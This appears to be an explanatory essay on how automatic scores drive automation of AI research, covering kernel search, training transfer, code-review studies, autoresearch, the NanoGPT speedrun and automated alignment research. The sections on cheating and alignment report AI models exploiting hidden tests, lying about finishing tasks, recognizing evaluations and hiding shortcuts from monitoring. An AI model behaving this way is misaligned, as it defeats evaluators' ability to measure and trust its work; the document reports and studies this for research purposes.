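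Search and training suit different tasks because a search needs a check only on the problem at hand, while training needs checks on many related problems. Google has one data-center scheduler, and a simulator that scores rules for it is enough for a search. Training a model on that simulator alone would mostly teach it to write rules for that scheduler. Training builds skill in areas such as programming, where developers can collect or generate hundreds of thousands of checkable problems.

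Training also makes later searches more productive by raising *p*, the chance that a candidate is an improvement, for every kernel the model works on afterwards. The rise from 3x to 52x on Anthropic's speed test is probably due in part to this, though the newer models may also have differed from the older ones in size and data.

A model trained on answers that can be checked keeps some of the benefit on problems with no answer key. Kim argues that this training rewards a model for spotting its own wrong turns and going back, because attempts that do so pass more often. The model then has a rough way to check its own work. Kim warns against confusing this learned approximation with the exact check used in training.

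### Why code and mathematics came first

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and Google and DeepSeek soon had their own. Developers make these models by applying a large amount of reinforcement learning to an ordinary language model, which has learned to imitate human text. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the policy researcher Helen Toner gives several reasons why so much of that training used mathematics and code. Step-by-step thinking helps in both, and success is impressive because many people regard them as hard. Code also sells well, and AI companies employ plenty of people who understand it.

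Her main reason is that computers can grade both at scale. A program can compare a number with an answer key, a proof checker can validate a formal proof, and a test suite can check software. With human graders, the length of training depends on how many graders a company can pay and how fast they work, and harder problems require more specialized graders. With automatic grading, it depends mainly on computing power, which the leading companies were buying in large quantities anyway.

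Toner also distinguishes being easy to check from having a definite answer. Whether a certain chemical reaction will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but someone has to run the experiment to find out. A poem that must meet a list of constraints has no single right answer, but a program can check many such constraints instantly. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, has trained models on similar tasks, such as writing a reply of a given length or including certain keywords. Much of AI research resembles the chemistry question. Which of two architectures will do better at full size has a definite answer, but finding it takes two full-size training runs.

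### How far the skill spreads

Toner sees two ways for AI to improve quickly beyond code and mathematics. Developers might find ways to grade other kinds of work automatically, or skill from the gradable areas might carry over. It is hard to tell from outside a company which is happening. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, was an early success outside mathematics and code. OpenAI said it had trained the model on browsing tasks made for the purpose. Toner wasn't sure whether the company had found a way to grade browsing at scale or whether a model with so much practice in reasoning needed only a little browsing practice.

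Yin and colleagues tested this question in a controlled experiment. They started each run from the same small model, used 5,000 practice problems, and changed only the kind of problem and the source of the reward. The reward came either from a check against a reference answer or from a judge trained on human preferences, which never saw a reference answer.

| Practice problems | Source of reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) |
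|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Competition mathematics | Reference answer | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Questions from many fields | Reference answer | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Questions from many fields | Learned judge | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Conversations | Learned judge | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The first two score columns show the percentage of problems solved, and the last shows the win rate against another model's replies. Practice on mathematics improved programming by 24 points, although the mathematics problems contain almost no code. It also improved replies to open-ended requests, but that gain soon leveled off. General-Reasoner, a 2025 model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many checkable problems but scored only 30.3 on the open-ended test.

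This result supports the forecast, because training with answer keys left the model well behind on work that has none. But the last row of the table counts against verifier's law. Training on conversations, without reference answers, improved mathematics and programming about as much as training on mathematics did. The mathematics-trained model had a clear advantage on only two of the seven tests of mathematics, science and programming. It solved 14.3% of a set of very hard contest problems, compared with 11.7% for the conversation-trained model, and scored 61.1% to 56.4% on a second programming test. When Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a model twice the size, the conversation-trained model led on the contest problems, 15.7% to 13.5%, and trailed by only 2 points on the second programming test.

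Other models graded the open-ended replies, and a judge used in testing may favor the same kinds of replies as the judge used in training. However, the order stayed the same with a second testing judge, and the gap persisted on a similar test when Yin and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting. A more serious limitation is that the models were small and the runs lasted only a few hours. A raw language model probably gains a lot from learning to use abilities it already has, which would fit the finding that training on only 1,000 conversations produced more than half of the mathematics gain. Companies train their leading models for much longer, and skills learned late in such a run may carry over less to other tasks.

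Evidence about the leading models is less controlled. In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update of its tests that added longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. Models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Designing evaluations is a real AI research task with no automatic score, so the forecast predicts this failure. How strongly the failure supports the forecast depends on how often the same staff would find a human researcher's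 designs useful.

AI agents have improved faster at paid freelance work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, measures how often they can complete jobs like those on the websites Upwork and Fiverr. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, the best agents now do passable work about a fifth of the time, up from 2.5% a year earlier. Few freelance jobs come with an automatic check, so weak scoring hasn't prevented rapid progress there. As with Deep Research, though, the improvement could come from transfer or from new ways of grading the work.

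### Passing the tests and finishing the job

Even in programming, the check often covers only part of the job. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. Human developers had already done each task and written tests for it, which the agent didn't see. Its code passed those tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions and found that the projects could not have accepted any of them as they stood.

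Four of the 15 submissions passed all the tests, but one of those four still got the main function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar errors. These faults were about as common in the submissions that passed as in those that failed, which suggests that the tests measured whether the code did its main job and little else. The sample is tiny, and the two projects have unusually high standards. The researchers estimated that the four would need an average of 26 minutes of human repair each, which means much of the work was useful.

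In a larger follow-up in March 2026, METR (2026) had four maintainers, who decide what goes into such projects, review 296 AI-written changes meant to fix problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR adjusted the AI results for the reviewers' inconsistency. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the benchmark's tests. The adjusted approval rate was 24 percentage points lower than the adjusted pass rate.

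The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually revises a change after the first review, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems.

The follow-up gives mixed evidence on whether the unscored part of the work is falling further behind. Approval rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but the difference shrank to 4 points, well within the margin of error, when METR included only the models that were the best of their time. The main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. The maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse, even though it passed the tests about as often as those two models.

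Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI warned in July 2026 that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it examined for such errors. In training, a mistaken rejection moves the model away from a correct method.

### Cheating on the check

Reward hacking is more damaging than a random grading error because training reinforces it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of a model's attempts are honest and pass 20% of the time, while 5% exploit a flaw in the check and pass 90% of the time. The average reward is 0.235, so by the formula above an exploiting attempt gets an average multiplier of +0.665 and an honest attempt gets −0.035. Honest attempts become slightly rarer even though 20% of them are correct. Training can't reinforce an exploit that the model never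 tries, but a more capable model is likely to find more exploits.

METR (2026) ran into the problem in June, when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In some cases it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depends almost entirely on how it counts such attempts.

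| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model couldn't have done the task honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The tasks it cheated on resemble the others |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable | Cheating shows the same ability as doing the task |

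The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, the rate that Newsroom America gives for METR's original plot, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

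Cheating varies too much between models to be a fixed consequence of training on verifiable rewards. On CheatBench, a test by the Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11% probability of cheating, compared with 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek and 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew. A tracker by the security company Gray Swan found a wider relative gap. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports its rates as 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both companies build reasoning models, so the details of the training, or of what follows it, must matter a great deal. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's researchers, says that telling a model to do its own work also sometimes helps.

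A low cheating rate is reassuring only if the test catches the cheating that occurs. Mazeika worries that developers may accidentally train models to hide their shortcuts from monitoring. METR shares this concern and says it could become more worried about a future model that appears to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

### From the score to the work

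An automatic score that is easy to compute predicts fast improvement in the score itself, but in the work only as far as the score covers it. A careful check of a kernel's speed and correctness covers nearly everything anyone wants from it. For code that runs an experiment, tests can confirm that the data loads and the program finishes, but they usually can't show whether the experiment compares the right two things. An agent could pass every test and still produce a misleading result.

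METR's 2025 estimates give a rough idea of how much the work that tests don't cover can matter. The original developers took an average of 1.3 hours (78 minutes) per task, and a submission that passed the tests still needed about 26 minutes of repair. If the agent's share of the work took no human time, a developer would finish these tasks three times as fast. Better test results couldn't raise that limit, because it depends on the documentation, formatting and other things that the tests leave out. The figures rest on four submissions and METR's guesses about repair time, and newer models probably need less repair. The same kind of limit would apply to an AI research project in which agents handle all the checkable steps and people do the rest.

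Transfer can raise the limit, and some evidence, such as the better code quality of Claude Sonnet 4.5, suggests that it does. But benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting this because mechanical scoring selects for clear-cut tasks, as the technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar gap in tests of AI research, which concentrate on software engineering and largely omit generating ideas and choosing among them. A model could therefore improve quickly on most of these tests without getting better at deciding what to work on.

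## Architecture, training recipes and data, where the affordable score is a stand-in

Developers can rarely run a full-size training run to test a model design or a training dataset directly. Such a run can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, so a team that tested one idea per run, one run at a time, would get about four results a year. Developers instead train small models, which can give a score in minutes. That is fast enough for an automated search, which is why the forecast puts this work in the middle of the order, but a search that improves the small models' scores may not improve the large model.

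### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

The best-known attempt to automate this work is Karpathy's autoresearch, which runs on one GPU and uses a stripped-down version of nanochat, his open-source code for training small language models. According to Garry's List, only three files matter. The first prepares the data and measures the result, and it stays fixed. The second contains about 630 lines of training code, which the agent can edit. The third is a page of plain English instructions written by the human.

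In each round, as Karpathy (2026) describes it, the agent changes the code, trains a model for five minutes and checks the validation loss, which is the loss on text the model didn't see in training. If the loss went down, the agent keeps the change and builds on it; otherwise it discards the change. This is the same kind of search that works for kernels, with a short training run in place of the timer.

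Karpathy let an agent work on a 12-layer nanochat model for about two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements (Kahn, 2026, *The Karpathy Loop*). *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (gu-log, 2026) reports that the gains added up and carried over to a 24-layer model. That model has roughly eight times as many weights, because nanochat widens its layers as it adds more of them. Together, the 20 changes cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours, or about 11%.

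The 24-layer test is better evidence than the 20 reductions in loss, because it measured how long a bigger model took to reach a fixed level of ability. But it covers only one increase in size, and Kahn describes even the larger model as fairly small. It also tested the 20 changes together, so some of them may do nothing.

In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the code behind the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and the time fell again, to 1.65 hours. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News (2026) that the agent mostly tuned settings but also wrote new architecture code, some of which helped, including a skip connection that carries information past some of the layers. The agent's architecture work in that round adapted designs that people had already tested on a similar model.

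The five-minute limit affects what the agent finds. The New Guard describes a run in which an agent tried 33 changes in about three hours, kept 7 of them and lowered the loss by 3.5%. Every change that helped made the model learn faster within the five minutes. Models with more layers lost because each training step took longer, so they completed fewer steps. An agent that sees only the score has no reason to doubt that large models should also have few layers, but this run doesn't show that. One reader on Hacker News raised the opposite danger, that a change could speed up learning in the first five minutes and then stop the model from improving further.

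A fixed time limit also makes the score depend on the chip. When another team gave the agent 16 GPUs of two types, it found that one type produced better scores. It then tried ideas on the other type and retested the best ones on the type that scored higher. On mixed hardware, an agent that missed this difference could easily credit a bad idea with a gain that came from the chip.

### Older searches and their random baselines

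Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning and design of machine-learning models, which companies have used for years. He replied that neural architecture search, the branch of AutoML that designs networks, was "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up.

Neural architecture search became prominent in 2016, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network to propose designs for others. They rewarded it for how accurately each design classified small images after training, and the search went through 12,800 designs. Many more elaborate methods followed, but much of this work lacked a comparison with random search. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, by Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar, made that comparison in 2019. They picked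 designs at random from the same set of possible designs, stopped the weak ones early, and did at least as well as a leading search method on two standard benchmarks. People had chosen that set, and if nearly every design in it is decent, a more sophisticated search can add little.

The same doubt applies to autoresearch. A commenter on Hacker News argued that Bayesian optimization, an older method that uses past results to choose the next settings to try, would have found most of the agent's changes much faster "if properly parameterized". To meet that condition, a person first has to list the settings worth varying. Autoresearch needs no list, which is an advantage even if its search is inefficient. To measure this advantage, someone would have to give an ordinary tuner, a random search and an agent the same number of GPU hours, much as Gideoni and colleagues did for mathematical problems.

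One useful result of the old searches was to square the output of ReLU. It was among the findings of *Primer*, an automated search for better language-model designs that David So and colleagues at Google published in 2021. METR (2026) lists squared ReLU among the techniques people brought into the NanoGPT speedrun early on. In the run that The New Guard describes, squared ReLU beat SwiGLU, the more elaborate function in Meta's LLaMA models.

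### How many runs a small improvement needs

Two training runs with identical code finish with slightly different losses, because each run starts from different random numbers, set by its *seed*. A researcher who wants to know whether a change helps therefore has to train each version several times and compare the averages. The standard formula for the number of runs is:

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²σ² / δ²

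- *n* is the number of runs per arm, meaning for each of the two versions.
- σ is the standard deviation of the loss, or how much it typically varies between identical runs.
- δ is the smallest improvement the researcher wants to detect.
- *z*₁ is 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test.
- *z*₂ is 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of size δ.

The factor of 2 is there because both averages are noisy. With σ = 0.002 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 × 4, or about 63 runs per arm. With δ = 0.01 it gives 0.63, so one run per arm is enough.

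| Noise (σ) | Improvement to detect (δ) | Runs per arm (*n*) | Time for both arms, at five minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 minutes |
| 0.002 | 0.002 | 16 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 63 | 10 hours 30 minutes |
| 0.0005 | 0.001 | 4 | 40 minutes |

The third case takes a night on one GPU with five-minute runs, but would take more than 31 years with three-month runs done one after another. An improvement of 0.001 is small, but a recipe can consist of dozens of such improvements, and a team that can't detect them individually has to guess which changes help.

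Karpathy's 700 experiments in two days averaged about four minutes each, which leaves little time for repeat runs. Suppose scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.002 and the agent ran each version once. A change that does nothing would beat the baseline half the time, and a real improvement of 0.001 would beat it only 64% of the time. A real improvement of 0.01 would almost never lose. So a loop of single runs finds large gains reliably but picks among small ones nearly at random. If the agent compares each new result with the best score so far, it may also reject a real improvement because an earlier run got a lucky score.

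The AI company Prime Intellect designed an experiment with this problem in mind. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on fixed seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the official target of 3.28. With this margin, a recipe whose true average loss is exactly 3.28 would pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts. If the losses follow a bell curve, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between runs.

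The researchers gave the agents a slightly high estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise itself, and those runs cluster at the top of the results. In 42 runs the agent also discovered that repeating a recipe with the same seed still changes the loss, because GPU computation isn't exactly reproducible, but changes it much less than a new seed does. An agent that knows this can compare two recipes on a shared seed and detect smaller differences with the same compute. The number of training runs needed is proportional to the square of the noise, so cutting σ from 0.002 to 0.0005 reduces it from 63 per arm to 4, as in the last row of the table.

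### What people and agents contributed to the NanoGPT speedrun

In the main speedrun, contestants train a model with 124 million weights to a loss of 3.28 on eight GPUs. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. A METR researcher went through the records with the help of Claude Code and rated, by their own judgment, how deep each idea was and where it came from.

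Shallow and moderate changes, such as switching to a newer software library or adjusting a schedule, account for about 21x of the 31x. Ideas imported directly from papers or libraries account for a factor of 6.7, which multiplies with 3.0 for adaptations and 1.6 for new inventions. So most of the progress on this stand-in came from the kind of work that agents already do well.

Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a human. One agent fused a kernel, another improved how kernels access memory, and a third worked on distributed training and skip connections. The fourth, Dualverse AI's Station, raised the minimum learning rate and started training on shorter sequences. Station also discovered that the compiled code was silently ignoring one of the settings, a bug people had missed for months. None of the four ideas reached the deeper end of METR's scale. METR doesn't conclude that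 agents' ideas are shallower than people's, because four records are too few and most recent human records look similar. Nobody has published how much compute the agents used or how many of their attempts failed.

Prime Intellect's experiment gives a clearer picture because it includes the failures. Its agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, had no internet access, and knew only that a better method existed. The best human recipe needed 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps in its first 24 hours and 2,726 after 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, GPT-5.5 closed 8%, and one model set no record. These figures come from each model's best run, and the researchers warn that luck plays a large part.

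None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method. Almost all found the same winning ideas, which resemble ideas in published papers, and their results differed because of how they ran their experiments. Weaker models dropped a whole family of ideas after one bad seed, or took a crash in their own code as proof that an idea didn't work. Stronger ones tested borderline results on three seeds and ran eight only when the noise justified it. They also retried ideas that had failed before the recipe changed, and removed changes that no longer helped. Every model had the same score available, so availability doesn't explain the spread from nothing to 82%. When the score is noisy, a good part of the skill is interpreting the results.

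Prime Intellect found in its earlier experiments that agents were very good at optimizer search and at stacking methods together but struggled to come up with ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. In the runs without internet access, Fable 5 got most of the way to the human record without seeing any human records. It had presumably read many of the relevant papers in training, however, so the result is better evidence that it can combine known ideas skillfully than that it can invent new ones.

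### One system under three scores

In 2026, the AI company Recursive published results for one system on three tasks, two of which use a small model as a stand-in.

| Task | Score | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat training | Validation loss, lower is better | 0.9372 | 0.9109 | 2.8% lower |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Seconds to reach the target loss | 79.7 | 77.5 | 2.8% lower |
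| 235 GPU kernels | Benchmark score, higher is better | 0.699 | 0.754 | 7.9% higher |

The kernel score improved most in percentage terms, which fits the forecast, but the percentages are not comparable. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can bring the loss near zero, and a 2.8% cut in loss could matter far more than a 2.8% cut in training time. The starting points also differ. The speedrun's 79.7 seconds was already about 7% faster than the March record on METR's list, after two years of effort by dozens of people, so there was probably little improvement left to find.

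The fall in loss was 0.0263, about 13 times the noise of 0.002 in the example above. If the real noise is near that size, a single run of each version would be enough to confirm the fall. Confirming the 2.2-second speedrun gain takes repeated runs, because a slightly faster recipe might reach the target on one seed and miss it on the next.

The results differ most in how useful they are to other developers. A faster kernel is immediately useful to anyone with the same chip, provided that the correctness tests avoid the faults that outsiders found in *KernelBench*. The speedrun recipe helps the few people who want to train a model with 124 million weights. The nanochat result has the same limitation, and both become valuable to a leading company only if the changes still work on a model thousands of times larger. All three figures come from Recursive itself.

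### From small models to large ones

The best evidence that small-scale findings can hold up at larger scale is Muon, an *optimizer* (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights). Muon set the third speedrun record, and METR counts it as original research. Developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two frontier-scale models thousands of times larger than the speedrun's 124-million-weight model. Humans invented Muon, however, and METR expects that tricks which help only at small scale won't carry over in the same way.

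Some settings transfer predictably from small models to large ones. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues showed in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) how to scale a model so that the best learning rate for a small version is also best for a large one. They tuned a model with 40 million weights and applied its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning used about 7% as much compute as the final training run. Their method covers settings such as the learning rate but can't predict whether a new architecture will still perform well at larger scale.

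Other settings don't transfer between model sizes without adjustment. nanochat's original batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each weight update, suited a 12-layer model. According to Mintlify, a 26-layer model worked better with a batch twice as large, and the larger batch helped cut training time by 5.2%. Karpathy then added a rule that sets the batch size from the number of layers. His documentation for *nanochat* now requires every proposed change to work at every depth. This protects against tricks that help only one size, but it makes the affordable score more expensive because contributors have to test at several sizes.

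A more serious problem is that tests on small models may miss the best ideas. METR cites a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the largest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefit grows with scale, such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. An idea like that might make no difference to a small model.

Karpathy's plan for the leading laboratories is to have a swarm of agents tune small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company tests 1,000 ideas at $1 each, the best 100 at $10, the best 10 at $100 and the winner at $1,000. The whole search costs $4,000, compared with $1 million for testing every idea at the largest size. This works well if an idea's rank stays roughly the same from stage to stage. But an idea that only starts to help at the $100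 size has at most a one in ten chance of passing each of the first two stages. It therefore has at most about a 1% chance of reaching the $100 stage, and if it is dropped earlier, the company won't find out that it would have helped.

Training could make this bias permanent. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that turns research ideas into code, runs the experiments, and uses the results as a reward for the model that proposes the ideas. This extends verifiable-reward training to research. But if the experiments are small, the model learns to propose ideas that work in small experiments, including those that stop working later.

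Experts disagree about how much small experiments reveal. Chan, Winter and colleagues think that low-compute experiments may tell researchers little about what works at the frontier, but they note that some extrapolations from very small scales already succeed and that research could improve them. The answer affects whether experiments limit AI progress as a whole. Because of this uncertainty, inventing architectures belongs further down the order of automation than tuning settings with a known scaling rule, which belongs close to kernels. Even for the optimizers their agents found, Prime Intellect's researchers say they have no strong conviction that such methods scale.

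### Choosing the data

The score for a dataset is the quality of a model trained on it, so data research has all the problems of architecture research. In addition, changing the data can change the meaning of the loss. The nanochat leaderboard, which records the time needed to match GPT-2, illustrates this. An entry has to beat GPT-2's score of about 0.2565 on CORE, a benchmark of language tasks.

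| Main change | Hours | Validation loss (lower is better) | CORE (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-layer baseline | 3.04 | 0.74833 | 0.2585 |
| 26 layers, lower-precision arithmetic | 2.91 | 0.74504 | 0.2578 |
| Larger batch | 2.76 | 0.74645 | 0.2602 |
| New dataset, NVIDIA's ClimbMix | 2.02 | 0.71854 | 0.2571 |

Changing the dataset cut training time by 27%, more than the 18% that Karpathy's agents later saved in two rounds. The leaderboard credits the change to Karpathy and another contributor, with no mention of an agent. An agent working in the packaged version of autoresearch couldn't have made it, because the data preparation is in the file that the agent may not edit.

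In this table, CORE got slightly worse each time the loss improved, and it improved the one time the loss got worse. The differences are small, the runs differ in length, and most of the disagreement could be noise. The disagreement at the last step has a more systematic cause if the held-out text also came from the new dataset, because the two losses would then measure predictions of different text. An agent that chose data by loss alone could get a better score by choosing repetitive, predictable text, but the resulting model would mainly be good at predicting that kind of text. To prevent this, developers can keep the held-out text the same for every dataset or use a benchmark like CORE, but then the agent has an incentive to pick data that resembles the benchmark.

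Researchers saw the difficulty before agents could do much of this work. In *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), the eight AI researchers interviewed placed creating a dataset among the easier tasks to automate, since it mostly involves writing code. Owen put improving a dataset in the unclear category. The interviews also produced a proposed test of dataset improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves an existing dataset and the model trained on it is scored on a metric chosen in advance, such as accuracy on a later task. This would turn data research into a search like autoresearch, with the same dependence on small models.

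An ordinary algorithm, with no language model proposing changes, has already done a restricted version of this. In *DoReMi* (2023), Sang Michael Xie and colleagues at Google and Stanford used a model with 280 million weights to decide how much text to take from each source in a public collection, then trained a model with 8 billion weights on the new mixture. The larger model matched the accuracy of one trained on the standard mixture in 2.6 times fewer training steps, and its final accuracy on downstream tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher. This is good evidence that data choices can carry over to a model about 30 times larger.

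The algorithm's task was easy in one respect, because it only had to set the proportions of a few sources that people had already collected. The speedruns leave even less choice over data. Every entry in the main contest trains on the same public dataset, and Prime Intellect's version fixes the data, the model and the architecture, leaving only the optimizer open. So the agents' records there are no evidence of how well agents choose data. Deciding which documents to collect, which to discard and what new examples to write is a much larger search, and each candidate needs a fresh training run before anyone can score it.

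## Alignment research with and without a score

Architecture researchers could test a design directly with a full-size training run. Alignment researchers often need much less hardware, but they can't directly measure how a powerful model will behave when it has the chance to do serious harm, because giving it that chance would be unsafe. They instead use indirect methods, such as honesty tests, measurements of a model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge how far the results apply to the model they care about.

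### The case for putting alignment last

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains why alignment research without a reliable score is hard to automate. It calls a research task *crisp* if experts reliably agree on what counts as success, as with a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment, and *fuzzy* if experts may reasonably disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check, such as telling whether a photo shows a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous to automate when human judgment is systematically wrong, because a model trained on human approval will learn to make the mistakes that people don't notice.

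The task that worries them most is combining all the evidence about a new model into one estimate of the probability that it is *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a model is safe, and each had a 20% chance of concluding this even if the model were scheming (these numbers are invented). If the papers' errors are independent, the chance that all ten would wrongly conclude that a scheming model is safe is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But the papers may all depend on one theory of how models behave. If that theory has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten papers would wrongly conclude that a scheming model is safe when it is false, the chance rises to about one in twenty. Reviewers could find nothing wrong with any individual paper and still be far too confident that the model is safe.

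Automation makes shared mistakes more likely. Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and a model that grades their work may make them too. According to Chan and colleagues, nobody has yet found a reliable way to use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and recent generations have become harder to oversee.

AI systems may also make mistakes that human reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that saves a test for scheming under the file name *scheming_test.py*. A capable model may recognize the test from the file name and behave well because it is being tested. Training against bad behavior can make that behavior harder to detect. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) cites an experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained a model not to express bad intentions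 in its written reasoning. The model stopped expressing them but kept reward hacking.

Tests can also differ from real use in ways unrelated to deception. Researchers at Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did, so a company that tests agents one at a time could miss how they behave in teams.

Scientists in other fields also make errors of judgment, but they can usually correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. In alignment, evidence of a mistake might arrive only after a company has released a dangerous model. Carlsmith makes the same contrast with capabilities research, where a mistake may ruin a training run but the team can try again.

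Bowkis and colleagues argue about danger more than timing. They expect agents to do a growing share of alignment research, and they worry that nobody will know whether it is right. They have little evidence of errors that slip past reviewers, which is almost inevitable because such errors go unnoticed. They report that on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of attempts, but people caught these errors.

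Carlsmith is more hopeful because he sorts alignment research by how people can check it. Some of it aims to improve a number, such as how often a model flatters its users. Much more is ordinary experimental science. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code became noticeably misaligned. No single number measures the worth of that finding, but others can repeat the experiment and test explanations for it. Carlsmith thinks such work is about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics. In some ways it should be easier, since researchers can look inside a model and run experiments at computer speed.

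The rest is *conceptual* research, which includes overall strategies, descriptions of possible threats and arguments that a system is safe. People can evaluate this work only by thinking and arguing about it, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record in similar fields, such as philosophy and futurism, fairly weak. His version of the forecast therefore has only this part of alignment research automating last. He isn't sure even of that, because conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments, and he already found AI systems better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

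### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which describes an experiment that measured progress on one alignment problem with a numerical score. People may one day have to train models smarter than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied a small version of this problem, with a weak model in place of the humans. The weak model had about half a billion weights and the strong one about 4 billion.

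In the main task, a model sees two replies to a chat message and has to pick the better one. The weak model labels a set of examples, with many mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. If the strong model simply copies its teacher, it learns the mistakes as well. A good training method gets it to use what it already knows to see past them. The researchers measured this with *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

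PGR = (result − weak baseline) / (ceiling − weak baseline)

- The result is the strong model's score after it learns from the weak model's labels.
- The weak baseline is the weak model's own score.
- The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on the correct labels.

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model, trained on correct labels, is right 80% of the time. A method that gets the strong model to 79.4% has a PGR of (79.4 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.97. A method that gets it to 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23.

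Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. They then set nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 on the problem. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction. The agents shared findings on a forum and sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, their best method reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

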